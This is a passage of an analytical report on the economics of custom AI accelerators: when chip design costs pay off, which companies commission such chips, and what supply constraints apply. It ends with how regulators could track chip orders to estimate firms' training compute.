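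*Mozart* (Jin, Lyu et al., 2025), a proposal for building accelerators from reusable parts, reports that designs at 5nm now often cost more than $100 million and concludes that custom chips are viable only for the highest-volume applications. That is broadly right, but "highest-volume" covers a wide range. By the simple formula, a buyer needs a computing bill of $111 million a year to justify a $100 million design. Few companies outside technology spend that much on one kind of computing, but it is a modest sum for a large AI developer.

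### The two-for-two rule

A simpler test, the two-for-two rule, comes from research on "ASIC Clouds", data centres filled with custom chips that all do the same job. Khazraee and colleagues take the rule from earlier work by some of the same researchers. It says that a firm at least breaks even if a year of running the job on existing hardware costs more than twice the NRE and the custom chip at least halves the total cost of ownership (TCO) for a given amount of computing.

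To prove it, let *k* be the improvement in cost, so that a yearly bill *B* falls to *B*/*k*. The firm saves

*B*(1 − 1/*k*)

each year. If *k* is at least 2, it saves at least half of *B*. If *B* is more than twice *F*, half of *B* is more than *F*. The savings therefore cover the NRE within a year.

Khazraee and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which YouTube spends $30 million a year converting video and a custom chip has an NRE of $10 million. If the chip halved the conversion cost, it would save $15 million a year and repay the NRE in eight months.

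The rule is sufficient but not necessary, because a large bill can make up for a small improvement. Over *T* years, the firm breaks even when

*k* = *BT* / (*BT* − *F*)

If the total bill over those years is twice the NRE, the chip has to be twice as cost-effective to break even, as the rule requires. If the bill is three times the NRE, the chip has to be only 1.5 times as cost-effective, and at ten times the NRE, only 1.11 times. If the bill is smaller than the NRE, even a chip that computed for free would lose money.

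Khazraee and colleagues thought the second condition was easy to meet, which left NRE as the main obstacle. By their figures, a 28nm neural-network chip was nearly 400 times as cost-effective as Nvidia's Tesla K20X. With an advantage that large, a custom design pays for itself almost as soon as the buyer's GPU bill exceeds the NRE. Their cheapest neural-network chip, at 40nm, would have done so once the GPU bill passed about $3 million. The comparison is badly out of date because the K20X had no circuits made for neural networks. Today's merchant accelerators consist largely of such circuits, so a custom chip has much less room to improve on them.

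### Checking the Chiplet Cloud result

Peng and colleagues applied this reasoning to ChatGPT, using a 2023 press estimate that the service cost over $700,000 a day to run, or $255 million a year. They estimated the NRE at $35 million and concluded that a 1.14-fold improvement in TCO per token (the unit of text that a language model generates) would justify the design.

The published 1.14-fold improvement is slightly too low for a one-year payback. It would cut the bill from $255 million to $224 million, saving $31 million, about $4 million less than the NRE. The correct figure is 255/(255 − 35), or 1.16. The published number equals 1 + 35/255, which would be correct if $255 million were the bill after the switch. Spreading the NRE over the 18-month server life that Peng and colleagues assume elsewhere would lower the required improvement to 1.10, so the error doesn't affect their conclusion.

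Their conclusion is much more sensitive to the NRE. At $100 million, their pessimistic case, a one-year payback needs a 1.65-fold improvement. A $300 million design cannot pay back in one year, because it costs more than the year's computing, but it can over three years with the same 1.65-fold improvement. A $500 million design would need a 2.9-fold improvement over three years. A computing bill of $255 million a year therefore easily justified a small, cheap chip, but is only borderline for a large modern accelerator.

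### Google researchers' estimate of deployment volume

The most detailed published calculation of break-even volume comes from Google, where Zhang, Huda and colleagues (2022), in *A Full-Stack Search Technique for Domain Optimized Deep Learning Accelerators*, described software called FAST that searches for accelerator designs automatically. They wanted to know whether a chip for a single AI model could ever be worth making. Their formula for return on investment, in the symbols used above, is

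return = (lifetime cost of the old hardware) × (1 − 1/*k*) / *F*

A return of 1 means the firm breaks even. This applies the reasoning behind the two-for-two rule over a three-year working life instead of one year.

Zhang and colleagues estimated labour by averaging Simba, a research chip that took about 12.5 engineer-years, and Tesla's self-driving chip, which took about 117. The average was about 65 engineer-years. At $240,000 per engineer-year plus 65% for overheads, labour came to $26 million, and they added the cost of masks and licensed circuit blocks. For the old hardware, they used the $199,000 list price of Nvidia's DGX A100, a server with eight GPUs, plus the cost of its electricity.

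The break-even volume ranged from 2,164 accelerators, for a chip 3.91 times as cost-effective as the old hardware, to 3,534, for one 1.84 times as cost-effective. Firms usually want to do better than break even, and to earn back four times their investment they would need roughly 8,700 to 14,100 accelerators.

Zhang and colleagues found that volume mattered more than performance. A firm that deployed 8,000 accelerators with a 1.5-fold improvement would earn a higher return than one that deployed 2,000 with a 100-fold improvement, because a chip can't save more than the cost of the hardware it replaces. A 1.5-fold improvement saves a third of that cost and a 100-fold improvement saves 99%, so the second firm saves about three times as much per accelerator but has only a quarter as many.

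These volumes are far below the ones in the table, mostly because the NRE is so low. The results imply an NRE of roughly $40 million to $45 million. If the design cost $500 million and everything else stayed the same, the same chips would break even at about 25,000 to 40,000 accelerators.

The improvements are also simulated, and the model mixes two baselines. Zhang and colleagues measured performance against a version of Google's TPU v3 modelled as if made on a newer manufacturing process, using performance per watt as a stand-in for performance per dollar. They took the prices from Nvidia's A100 because Google keeps the TPU's costs confidential. They call the calculation hypothetical, and its structure is more useful than its totals.

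Zhang and colleagues also argue that the formula is too strict, because it counts only the savings from replacing existing hardware. A faster chip may also bring in revenue. They cite an experiment in which a half-second delay in Bing search reduced revenue per user by 1.2%. A new chip may also make it practical to run a larger model, and demand may grow after deployment. A firm could therefore reasonably commission a chip that looked likely only to break even, so any threshold an overseer uses to predict who will order chips is approximate.

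### Why some estimates put design cost at $108 a chip

Some published figures make design look like a minor expense. CSET's *AI Chips* modelled a 5nm accelerator with the same area as Nvidia's P100 GPU. CSET put the cost per chip at $108 for design, $238 for foundry manufacturing, and $80 for packaging and testing, a total of $426, according to 雷锋网's *The total cost of a TSMC 5nm chip exceeds 2,900 yuan?* (2020).

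CSET's design cost of $108 per chip is low because it is spread over a very large number of chips. 雷锋网 quotes an IBS estimate of $476 million for designing a 5nm chip, which implies 4.4 million chips at $108 per chip. ALLPCB reports a higher IBS estimate of $542 million, which implies 5 million. That volume is realistic for a successful merchant chip. In its cost model for the B200, Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia will ship 4.5 million to 5.0 million Blackwell-generation chips. A firm that made only 100,000 chips for its own use would pay about $5,400 per chip for the same $542 million design, or 50 times as much.

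Jones (2020), in *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices*, criticised CSET's manufacturing figures for assuming that TSMC's capital loses about 25% of its value each year and that the relationship between costs and profit margins is the same at every process node. TSMC writes off equipment evenly over five years and buildings over ten, so even a new 5nm factory depreciates by less than 20% a year. Profit margins also tend to be lower on new nodes and higher on old ones, where the equipment has already been paid off. Jones thought CSET's wafer prices were too low at 90nm and too high at 5nm, but not by a factor of ten.

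Jones's company sells competing cost models, but his criticisms rest on TSMC's published accounting rules and seem sound. Even so, these criticisms make little difference to the break-even volume. A 30% lower price for 5nm wafers would reduce the cost of a chip by only about $70, whereas cutting production from 5 million units to 100,000 adds more than $5,000 per chip. SemiAnalysis's objection that popular estimates of design cost are too high matters more. With a design cost of $75 million, each chip's share would be $15 for a merchant selling 5 million and $750 for a firm making 100,000.

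### Rising demand and high merchant prices

A buyer needs enough demand to justify commissioning a chip, and demand has been rising faster than design costs. The hardware cost of the leading AI supercomputers has grown 1.9-fold each year, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. If a firm spent $100 million a year on suitable work and its spending grew at that rate, its annual spending would pass the $560 million needed to justify a $500 million design in less than three years. Epoch AI estimates that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown by about 3.3 times a year since 2022, although part of that growth comes from better chips. By contrast, the cost of a frugal design has at most roughly doubled over the several years from 7nm to 3nm.

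Growth in total demand for AI chips doesn't guarantee more buyers of custom designs, because most of it could come from firms that already use enough chips to justify one. But the economics don't fix the number of firms above that threshold, or establish which ones have passed it in 2026. An overseer who listed likely buyers based on today's spending would have to keep revising the list.

Shortages lower the threshold further. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reports that AI companies have had to limit customers' usage, raise prices or cut research because they can't get enough computing power (CNAS 2026). An extra chip is worth more to such a firm than the merchant's price, because without it the firm has to turn away revenue. This benefit depends on custom chips adding to the firm's supply, but they compete with Nvidia's chips for the same foundry capacity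 and high-bandwidth memory.

The threshold also depends on how much profit merchant vendors take. By Cuofano's figures, a B200 that sells for $30,000 earns Nvidia a gross margin of about 79%. This margin lets a custom chip save money even if it does less work than a B200. If Nvidia sold the B200 for $12,800, twice its production cost, a custom chip with *r* = 0.8 would cost $12,000 but replace only $10,240 of merchant hardware, so the design would never pay for itself. Even a custom chip that matched the B200 would save only $800, and a $500 million design would need 625,000 units to break even.

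The design partner's margin raises the number of chips a buyer needs to break even. A firm that could get its chips at a production cost of $6,400, instead of paying $12,000, would need 58,000 units to repay a $500 million design at *r* = 0.5, down from 167,000. At *r* = 0.8, it would need 28,000.

Nvidia's margin makes the NRE almost trivial for the largest buyers. The Live in the Future blog post *Nvidia's 75% Gross Margin Created 8 Custom Chip Programs* calculates that OpenAI could recover a $500 million design cost in 24 days. That implies savings of $7.6 billion a year, and the 24 days start only once the chip has taken over the work, after years of design and deployment. The exact number deserves little weight, but for a company that spends many billions of dollars on compute, a late or mediocre chip is a bigger risk than the design cost.

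Nvidia could therefore reduce the number of firms that commission chips by cutting its prices or offering discounts to the customers most likely to leave. A firm that dropped its custom chip in return for a discount might keep using as much computing power but would no longer appear among the buyers of custom chips.

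## Who orders custom AI chips, and does design cost keep their number small?

As of late 2026, Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI each have a custom AI accelerator in service or in shipment. ByteDance, Fujitsu and Tesla also have projects, but these are either poorly documented or only partly meant for data centres. The first five all spend far more on computing than is needed to justify the cost of designing a chip. Several companies without their own chip do too, which suggests that design cost is not the only thing keeping the number small.

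### The eight companies

| Commissioning firm | Latest chips | Node and foundry | Design partner | Known volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Ironwood (seventh-generation TPU), in volume; TPU 8i, shipping since mid-2026 | Ironwood: 3nm, TSMC | Broadcom, MediaTek | Analysts forecast 3 million TPUs for 2026 |
| Amazon | Trainium3, available since December 2025 | 3nm, TSMC | Marvell, Alchip | Over 1 million Trainium chips of all generations by December 2025 |
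| Microsoft | Maia 200, in service since January 2026; Maia 300, due in 2027 | Maia 200: 3nm, TSMC | Marvell or Broadcom (accounts differ) | Undisclosed; several gigawatts planned from 2027 |
| Meta | MTIA 300 to 500, rolling out through 2027 | Reportedly 3nm, TSMC | Broadcom | Hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips so far |
| OpenAI | Jalapeño, first shipments in mid-2026 | 3nm, TSMC | Broadcom | 1.3 gigawatts planned for 2027 |
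| ByteDance | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Broadcom | Undisclosed |
| Fujitsu | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Broadcom | Undisclosed |
| Tesla | AI5, taped out; AI6, in development | AI5: TSMC and Samsung; AI6: Samsung | None named | $16.5 billion manufacturing contract for AI6 |

Most of these entries come from Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026), updated with later announcements. Google has the oldest programme and has designed seven generations of TPU with Broadcom since 2014. Google keeps control of the architecture and software, while Broadcom does the layout and supplies the high-speed links, power management and packaging, according to a separate Tom's Hardware article. The analyst Bajarin reports in *Custom ASIC Is No Longer One Market* (2026) that Google has split its eighth generation into one chip for training and another for inference.

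Amazon does much of its chip design at Annapurna Labs, an Israeli company it bought in 2015, and gets help from Marvell and Alchip. By October 2025, about 500,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips were running at one campus in Indiana for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

Microsoft's *Maia 200* confirms the node and foundry of the company's current chip and lists the chip's first location as a data centre region near Des Moines, Iowa. The design partner is less clear. Tom's Hardware names Marvell, but Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft planned to rely more on its own "Broadcom-made silicon". Both could be right if Microsoft has used different partners for different generations.

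Meta announced four new generations of its MTIA chip in March 2026, with a new one roughly every six months. It also planned to put an in-house chip called Iris into production in September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic confirmed it is designing custom chips for Claude*. Meta says MTIA does not replace Nvidia's GPUs, and in February it expanded its partnership with Nvidia to cover millions of chips.

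Broadcom told investors in September that it had begun shipping Jalapeño chips to OpenAI, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. Broadcom expects OpenAI to deploy 1.3 gigawatts of them in 2027. At 700 watts each, that would be almost 1.9 million chips if they used all the power, or around 900,000 if cooling, networking and other equipment used as much power as the chips.

ByteDance and Fujitsu are on the list because Tom's Hardware includes them among Broadcom's confirmed customers, but it doesn't name a chip for either. Tesla is a borderline case because it designs chips for its cars as well as for data centres, and it currently relies on Nvidia for training.

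### Plans, rumours and chips for sale

Anthropic is the company most likely to join the list of those ordering custom AI chips. Reuters reported in April 2026 that Anthropic was exploring the idea but had no dedicated team. In July, according to *Anthropic is in talks with Samsung to manufacture a custom AI chip* (Constantin, 2026), it was talking to Samsung about manufacturing but had not decided what the chip would be for or how powerful to make it. It could still have dropped the project at that point. In August it confirmed that it was building a design team, which is an early step toward producing a chip.

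The evidence for other newcomers is weaker. Analysts have named Apple, and SoftBank with its chip-design subsidiary Arm, as possible future customers of Broadcom. Arm is also developing a central processor to work alongside OpenAI's accelerator, but that would make Arm a supplier to OpenAI's programme rather than the owner of its own. Mistral's chief executive has said that the French AI developer is considering its own chip.

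The customer list of Broadcom, the largest design partner for custom chips, is a poor guide to who commissions them, because a customer may buy chips that another company commissioned. Its six core customers in June 2026 included Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, according to *Broadcom advances OpenAI custom chip program, expands Anthropic AI compute initiative* (Hsiao, 2026). Anthropic buys Google's TPUs from Broadcom and did not commission their design. Broadcom expects to deliver 1 gigawatt of these TPUs in 2026 and 5 gigawatts in 2027, which would make Anthropic its largest customer for custom accelerators in 2027.

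Start-ups that design accelerators for sale, such as Cerebras, Groq, SambaNova, Tenstorrent and Etched, belong in a separate category because they pay for a design but expect other companies to use the chips. Their products count as merchant chips here, even when the start-up also runs some of them itself and rents out the computing power.

### Fewer suppliers than buyers

The companies that order custom chips are not the smallest group in the supply chain.

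| Stage | Main companies | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning firms | Five with chips in service or shipping, three others with projects | Google and Amazon have the largest known volumes |
| Design partners | Broadcom, Marvell, MediaTek, Alchip, GUC | Broadcom and Marvell have about 95% of the market |
| Leading-edge foundries | TSMC, Samsung | TSMC has about 90% of capacity at 5nm and below |
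| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Almost all supply comes from these three |

The 95% figure is from Tom's Hardware, which doesn't explain how it measured the market. It is plausible as a share of revenue. Broadcom's revenue from AI semiconductors was $16.7 billion in the quarter to 2 August 2026. Custom accelerators accounted for 73% of that, or about $12 billion, which is 12 times Alchip's revenue for the whole of 2025. However, much of Broadcom's revenue is for finished chips that it buys from TSMC and resells. The smaller partners probably have a larger share of designs than of revenue.

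Design partners also do different amounts of the work. Bajarin describes different business models among the five, from managing a whole programme, as Broadcom does, to doing only the layout for a customer that has done the rest. Gross margins range from the teens for the narrowest role to the mid-50s for the broadest. A commissioning firm may use several partners for one family of chips, so a single partner may not see the whole programme.

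The figure for TSMC's share is Epoch AI's central estimate, with a range of 85% to 95%. TSMC makes chips for all five leading commissioning firms. Samsung, its main competitor, also makes memory, so news that a company is "working with Samsung" can mean several things. For example, *OpenAI Picked Broadcom for Its First Custom AI Chip* (Ehsan, 2026) notes that OpenAI's September announcement did not specify whether Samsung would supply memory, manufacture processors or contribute to the design.

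The memory chip industry became concentrated for reasons other than design cost. It had more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s. Repeated cycles of overbuilding and falling prices bankrupted most of them, according to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026).

### Is design cost the barrier?

On the assumptions used earlier, a $500 million design pays for itself once a company's computing bill reaches about $560 million a year. This threshold does not appear to be what keeps the number of buyers small. Having a custom chip does not seem to be the norm among companies well above it, and the smallest firms that commission chips do not seem to be close to it.

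Anthropic is the clearest example of a company that could afford to design a chip long before it started one. Analysts at the bank Mizuho estimated that Broadcom would earn $21 billion from Anthropic in 2026. A custom chip that saved 2.4% of that sum would repay a $500 million design in a year. Yet in April 2026 Anthropic had no chip team. It may have grown too fast to have had time to build one. According to Anthropic, its annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion in April. But in October 2025 it had already committed to using up to a million TPUs, several times the volume needed to repay a design. Anthropic also had less to gain from its own chip because it could get Google's and Amazon's custom chips without paying for a design.

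Oracle and xAI are also large spenders, and Tom's Hardware doesn't mention a custom accelerator from either. CNAS lists Oracle with Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta as planning almost $700 billion of combined capital spending in 2026, most of it for AI. If Oracle's share were only 1%, it would be spending about $7 billion, over 12 times the threshold. At $30,000 a chip, xAI's 200,000-chip Colossus would have cost $6 billion, or $2 billion a year over three years.

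Oracle's absence makes sense because it rents computing power to customers who bring their own software and often want Nvidia's chips. Oracle can't make them move to a custom chip, so much of its spending doesn't count towards the threshold. This limit on usable demand would remain even if designing a chip were free.

The companies that do commission chips are also far above the break-even volume. At the illustrative prices used earlier, a $500 million design breaks even at 42,000 to 167,000 chips. OpenAI's plans for 2027 imply around 900,000 chips, and Amazon has deployed more than a million. If design cost were the main barrier, companies that need only 50,000 or 200,000 chips should be commissioning them too, but no publicly reported volume is clearly that small.

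There are two reasons for caution about this missing middle. First, small programmes attract less press coverage, and Alchip and GUC both earn substantial design fees from customers that rarely identify themselves publicly. Some of them may be ordering accelerators for their own use. Second, chips take time to design, so a company that has only just crossed the threshold would not have one yet, even if design cost were its only obstacle. If a company's computing bill has grown 1.9-fold a year, like the hardware cost of leading AI supercomputers, a bill of $560 million today was about $155 million two years ago.

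For the largest companies, though, the cost of designing a chip is minor. Suppose Meta spent $300 million designing each of its six-monthly chips, with no savings from reusing earlier work. That would come to $600 million a year, about 0.5% of the $115 billion to $135 billion it expects to invest in 2026. Google has also decided to make separate chips for training and inference, which would make little sense if it were struggling to spread its design costs over enough chips.

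Start-ups can raise this much money too. Groq announced a $640 million funding round in August 2024, and Tenstorrent raised almost $700 million that December. Either sum would cover a $500 million design. But a start-up can't use that money to buy a workload that needs hundreds of thousands of chips.

Deploying chips costs much more than designing them. Broadcom arranged financing for its AI customers with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone, and in June closed a first tranche of $35 billion for a 1-gigawatt deployment by Anthropic. That is 70 times the cost of a $500 million design. Even at the break-even volume of 167,000 chips, a company paying $12,000 a chip would spend $2 billion on hardware, four times the design cost. Few companies can raise such sums, but a company buying merchant chips would have to raise them too.

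### Packaging, wafers and memory

A company with a finished design still needs factory capacity, and this has been scarce. Tom's Hardware gives these allocations of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity in 2026:

| Company | Share of CoWoS capacity | Wafers |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | about 60% | 595,000 |
| Broadcom | about 15% | 150,000 |
| AMD | about 11% | 105,000 |
| Everyone else | about 14% | about 140,000 |

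The last row is the remainder. It has to cover every design partner except Broadcom, including Marvell and Alchip with their work for Amazon.

A newcomer would need only a small part of the year's packaging capacity. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm², and Tom's Hardware puts the limit for a conventional package at roughly 2,500 mm². Allowing for wasted space at the edges and some failures, one wafer might yield 20 packages. An order of 42,000 chips would then take 2,100 wafers, or 0.2% of the year's capacity, and 167,000 chips would take 0.8%. The share of processor wafers would also be small. If each wafer yields 40 good dies, 42,000 single-die chips need just over 1,000 wafers. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC shipped almost 1.3 million 3nm wafers in 2025.

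A small programme is therefore still physically possible when capacity is scarce, but getting any allocation is difficult while existing customers want more. CNAS says that TSMC reportedly refused requests for extra capacity from both Nvidia and Broadcom, and that it has reserved capacity for customers with a long record of steady orders, such as Apple, even at lower prices. This favours established buyers over newcomers, and would put Apple in an unusually good position if it decided to order an AI accelerator.

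Sources disagree about which shortage most limits AI chip production. Tom's Hardware wrote in May 2026 that packaging was a tighter constraint than wafer production. That same month, CNAS thought wafers and memory were tighter, and cited SemiAnalysis's description of packaging as "tight but easing". CNAS has the better case, since TSMC's chief executive called wafer supply the bottleneck. TSMC's 3nm lines have run at or above their planned capacity since late 2025, and customers have booked its 2nm capacity through 2028. But packaging shortages still affect individual companies, and one reportedly led analysts to cut their forecast for Google's 2026 output from 4 million chips to 3 million.

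A company that orders its own chip from Broadcom must also find memory for it, because Broadcom doesn't supply any. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said shortages could delay customers' deployments. High-bandwidth memory takes three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary memory, and manufacturers cut investment in 2023 and 2024, when they were losing money. Long-term contracts now cover much of the output, so a latecomer may be unable to buy more at any price.

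These shortages limit how many chips companies get more than how many companies order them. Google lost a quarter of its forecast output but kept commissioning chips. But a company without an allocation risks paying for a design and then waiting years to manufacture it, which is a good reason not to start.

### Engineers and software

Few people have taken a large accelerator from architecture to production, and companies recruit them from one another. Anthropic, for example, hired Clive Chan, who had helped build OpenAI's chip programme. It has also advertised for people who have "shipped silicon" to join its chip team, with a salary range of $320,000 to $485,000.

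The shortage of engineers also raises design cost, so the two causes overlap. The middle of Anthropic's salary range is about $400,000, or around $660,000 a year after adding 65% for overheads, the rate Google's researchers used in their cost model. If 200 engineers cost that much for two years, the middle estimate for a large accelerator would rise from $300 million to nearly $390 million. That is probably too high, since the listing seems to be for a senior role and many of the 200 would work for the design partner. But higher pay does not quickly create more engineers with the right experience, so a company with the whole budget ready could still wait a year or more for a team.

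A chip can fail because of its software even after a company has paid to design it. Intel can easily afford to design a chip like its Gaudi 3 accelerator, a merchant product. Tom's Hardware reports that Gaudi 3 struggled with immature software and missed its targets, and that Intel cut its shipment goals by more than 30% in 2024. Microsoft offers outside developers a software kit for Maia 200, including a compiler and support for PyTorch, a widely used programming framework.

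A company that runs a few models of its own can adopt a new chip more easily, because it only has to adapt those models. A cloud company with thousands of customers would have to persuade many of them to adapt theirs. Anthropic is better prepared than most newcomers, as it already runs Claude on Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. Adding another chip would still take work, but its engineers have experience moving models between chips.

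### Tesla's Dojo and Microsoft's Maia

Tesla is one of two rich companies that have had serious trouble with custom chips. It spent years developing Dojo, a training system built around its own D1 chip, which TSMC made at 7nm with 50 billion transistors and an unusual network of 354 cores. Tesla disbanded the team in August 2025. The lead architect, Peter Bannon, left, as did about 20 engineers who founded a start-up called DensityAI. Elon Musk explained that Tesla's plans had converged on a later chip, AI6.

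Tesla could clearly afford to keep designing chips, since its manufacturing contract for AI6 is worth $16.5 billion. Design cost may still have contributed to its decision to drop one of its two chip architectures, since each needed its own engineers, masks and software, and the remaining one could do both jobs. So design cost seems to have reduced the number of chips Tesla develops, but Tesla still commissions them.

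Microsoft's first accelerator, Maia 100, failed in a different way. TSMC made a working 5nm chip, but Microsoft had too little work that suited it. The Decoder reports that Microsoft began developing the chip in 2019 for image processing and announced it in late 2023, by which time large language models had become the main source of demand. Microsoft used it for little beyond internal testing.

The next chip, Maia 200, ran at least six months late, which moved mass production from 2025 to 2026, according to Reuters' *Microsoft's next-gen AI chip production delayed to 2026, The Information reports* (2025). OpenAI had asked for new features late in development, and the changes made the design unstable in simulation. TechSpot adds that Microsoft was short of staff and that some teams lost up to a fifth of their members under deadline pressure. A larger design budget might have helped with pay,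 but not with OpenAI's late requests.

People involved in Microsoft's Maia 200 project expected the chip to fall well short of Nvidia's Blackwell. At about that time, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, asked why anyone would build a chip that was no better than one they could buy. The obvious reason is price, but Maia 200 also looks more competitive than the forecasts suggested. Microsoft rates it at just over 5 petaFLOPS (5 million billion operations a second) at 8-bit precision, about the same as the figure Tom's Hardware gives for Blackwell, though peak ratings are a poor guide to speed on real work.

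Microsoft says Maia 200 delivers 30% more performance per dollar than the newest hardware it already had. If that is right, the same work costs 23% less. A $500 million design would then pay for itself in three years if it replaced about $720 million of computing a year. Microsoft doesn't say whether its figure includes design costs.

Microsoft has since announced Maia 300, in October 2026, and plans to deploy several gigawatts of Maia chips from 2027 as the main inference system for its own products, according to InfoQ's *Microsoft Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions* (2026). Some engineers doubt the efficiency claims made with the announcement.

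Microsoft's experience is the best argument that design cost matters more than the cost of a single design suggests. A newcomer may need two or three designs before one is really useful. Three designs at $300 million each cost $900 million, and if only the last one saves money, it has to replace $1 billion of computing a year to repay them all. Microsoft can afford that, but a company that spends $600 million a year on computing probably can't, even though a single successful $300 million design would pay for itself almost twice over. The risk of failure therefore considerably raises the annual computing spending needed to justify a custom chip, but the threshold is still far below what Oracle or Anthropic spends.

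### What design cost explains

Design cost explains why most users of AI will never order a chip. Anthropic said in April 2026 that more than 1,000 business customers were each spending over $1 million a year with it. A customer spending $1 million a year would have to spend 83 times as much to justify even a low-cost $75 million design. If design were free, some of these companies might order a few thousand chips suited to their own work, but the fixed cost rules that out, whatever happens to packaging or memory.

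Design cost explains much less about the companies that spend a billion dollars or more on AI computing. At least eight companies appear to spend that much: the five leading firms that commission custom chips, Anthropic, Oracle and xAI. The last three could all have paid for a design by 2025. Whether they did depended less on design cost than on how much of their work could move to a new chip, whether they could hire a team, and whether they could get comparable chips from someone else. Design cost probably limits the number of potential buyers to perhaps a few dozen, and these other factors probably keep the actual number below ten. The "few dozen" is a guess, because companies rarely publish what they spend on AI computing.

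This matters for oversight because the other causes are changing at different speeds. Packaging capacity is projected to grow about sevenfold in three years, from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 90,000–110,000 at the end of 2026, according to Epoch AI. TSMC's chief executive expects supply of its chips to catch up with demand only in 2027. The head of SK Hynix thinks the memory shortage could last until 2030. Experienced engineers are moving to new employers, for example from OpenAI to Anthropic and from Tesla to DensityAI. A regulator that assumed design cost would permanently limit the group to today's five companies could miss new buyers as these limits ease.

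More supply could also reduce the number of companies that order custom chips, by making Nvidia's chips easier to get and perhaps cheaper. A company like Mistral might then decide it didn't need its own chip.

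## What could an overseer learn from a chip order?

The group of companies that commission chips may change within a few years, so an overseer would want to spot a newcomer before its chips are running. This is possible in principle because a custom chip generates commercial records starting about two years before it enters service. The records show who is paying for the chip, roughly how powerful it will be and how many the buyer will get, but not what the buyer will use it for.

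### The records a custom chip leaves

OpenAI's Jalapeño chip illustrates the timing. OpenAI began hiring the chip team in mid-2024 and reached tape-out in late 2025, which it says was nine months after the initial design. By June 2026, OpenAI had samples running AI models in its lab at the speed and power planned for production, and it aimed to deploy the first chips by the end of the year. The table combines these dates with Epoch AI's estimates of manufacturing times.

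| Record | Who holds it | Time before operation | What it reveals | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design contract | Commissioning firm, design partner | About 2 years | Owner, process node, target performance, expected volume | Whether the chip will work |
| Licences for design software and circuit blocks | Software and circuit vendors | 1–2 years | That a project exists, perhaps its type of memory | Performance, quantity |
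| Tape-out and mask order | Foundry | About 1 year | Die size, approximate peak performance | Quantity |
| Wafer starts | Foundry | About 6 months | Upper limit on quantity | Number of working chips |
| Memory and packaging | Memory makers, packaging firm | 2–4 months; bookings earlier | Memory per chip, number of chips | Location |
| Delivery | Design partner, board maker, data centre | Weeks to months | Number of chips, location | Workload, model, purpose |

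An overseer could learn of a custom chip earliest from its design contract, and the design partner's forecasts can cover several years. According to CRN, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told investors in September 2026 that Anthropic could add 10 gigawatts of Broadcom-supplied chips in 2028, and that Broadcom expected to ship $350 billion of AI semiconductors to its main customers within two years. A regulator who could read Broadcom's order book would see much of the planned custom capacity well in advance, but a customer can still cancel a chip or find that it doesn't work.

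Licences are less informative. Engineers use the same design software for many kinds of chip, so a software licence shows that someone is designing a chip but little about what kind. A licence for a circuit that connects a 3nm processor to high-bandwidth memory is a much better clue, although the vendor may see only the design partner's name.

At tape-out, the foundry receives the complete layout. Someone who understood it could estimate the chip's peak performance by counting its arithmetic units. A chip with a million units, each doing two operations per cycle at 2.5 billion cycles a second, would have a peak of 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. A foundry can manufacture the chip without making this estimate, so an inspector would probably have to ask the commissioning firm for the chip's documentation.

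Wafer orders are the first firm evidence of how many chips will be made, but they may not show who will own them. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom orders Google's TPUs from TSMC and then sells them to Google. Broadcom also sells TPUs to Anthropic. TSMC could therefore know that it was making a TPU without knowing whether Google or Anthropic would own it.

Memory and packaging orders are the clearest sign that a chip is for AI. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used about 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and 87% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity, but only about 10% of TSMC's advanced wafers. Apple alone probably used more 3nm wafers than all four. A large wafer order could easily be for phones, but a large order for wafers, CoWoS and high-bandwidth memory together almost certainly isn't. This test would miss an accelerator that kept all its memory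 on the die, like the one Peng and colleagues proposed.

Delivery records show where chips go but not when they start running. Tan said that Broadcom could ship "significantly more" but wondered whether customers would deploy the chips on time, since unfinished buildings and memory shortages can delay them. Finished chips may also wait with a supplier. According to Epoch AI, manufacturing partners hold all of Google's and Amazon's stock.

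A chip's design only hints at its use. Jalapeño, for example, is an inference chip, but OpenAI says it can run any large language model. Even complete records would therefore not show whether the chips were serving ChatGPT or another model, or who was using it.

### From wafers to training capacity

An overseer can turn a wafer order into a rough estimate of computing capacity. Suppose a firm orders 10,000 wafers and each yields 40 good large dies, with one die per chip. That makes 400,000 chips. If each has a peak of 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and achieves 40% of it in training, then over 90 days (7.8 million seconds) they perform

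400,000 × (5 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 6 × 10²⁷ operations

This is about 600 times the 10²⁵ operations at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

The number of good dies is uncertain because foundries don't publish yields for individual chips. About 62 whole dies of 800 mm² fit on a 300 mm wafer, so 40 good ones imply a yield of 65%. Epoch AI gives a typical range of 50% to 85% for advanced nodes, with lower yields for larger dies. Mature CoWoS packaging then loses another 1% to 5% of chips. Utilisation, the share of peak performance that a training run achieves, depends on the owner's software and network. The table uses a range of 25% to 50%.

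| Case | Working chips per wafer | Total chips | Utilisation | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 29 | 290,000 | 25% | 2.8 × 10²⁷ |
| Central | 40 | 400,000 | 40% | 6.2 × 10²⁷ |
| High | 52 | 520,000 | 50% | 1.0 × 10²⁸ |

The high case is 3.6 times the low one, and yield and utilisation contribute about equally to the gap. An error of this size hardly matters if the overseer only wants to know whether a firm could train a very large model. Even if the firm used only a quarter of its chips for training, the central estimate would still be about 150 times the EU threshold. The error would matter a great deal if a treaty capped each country's capacity and an order came close to the cap.

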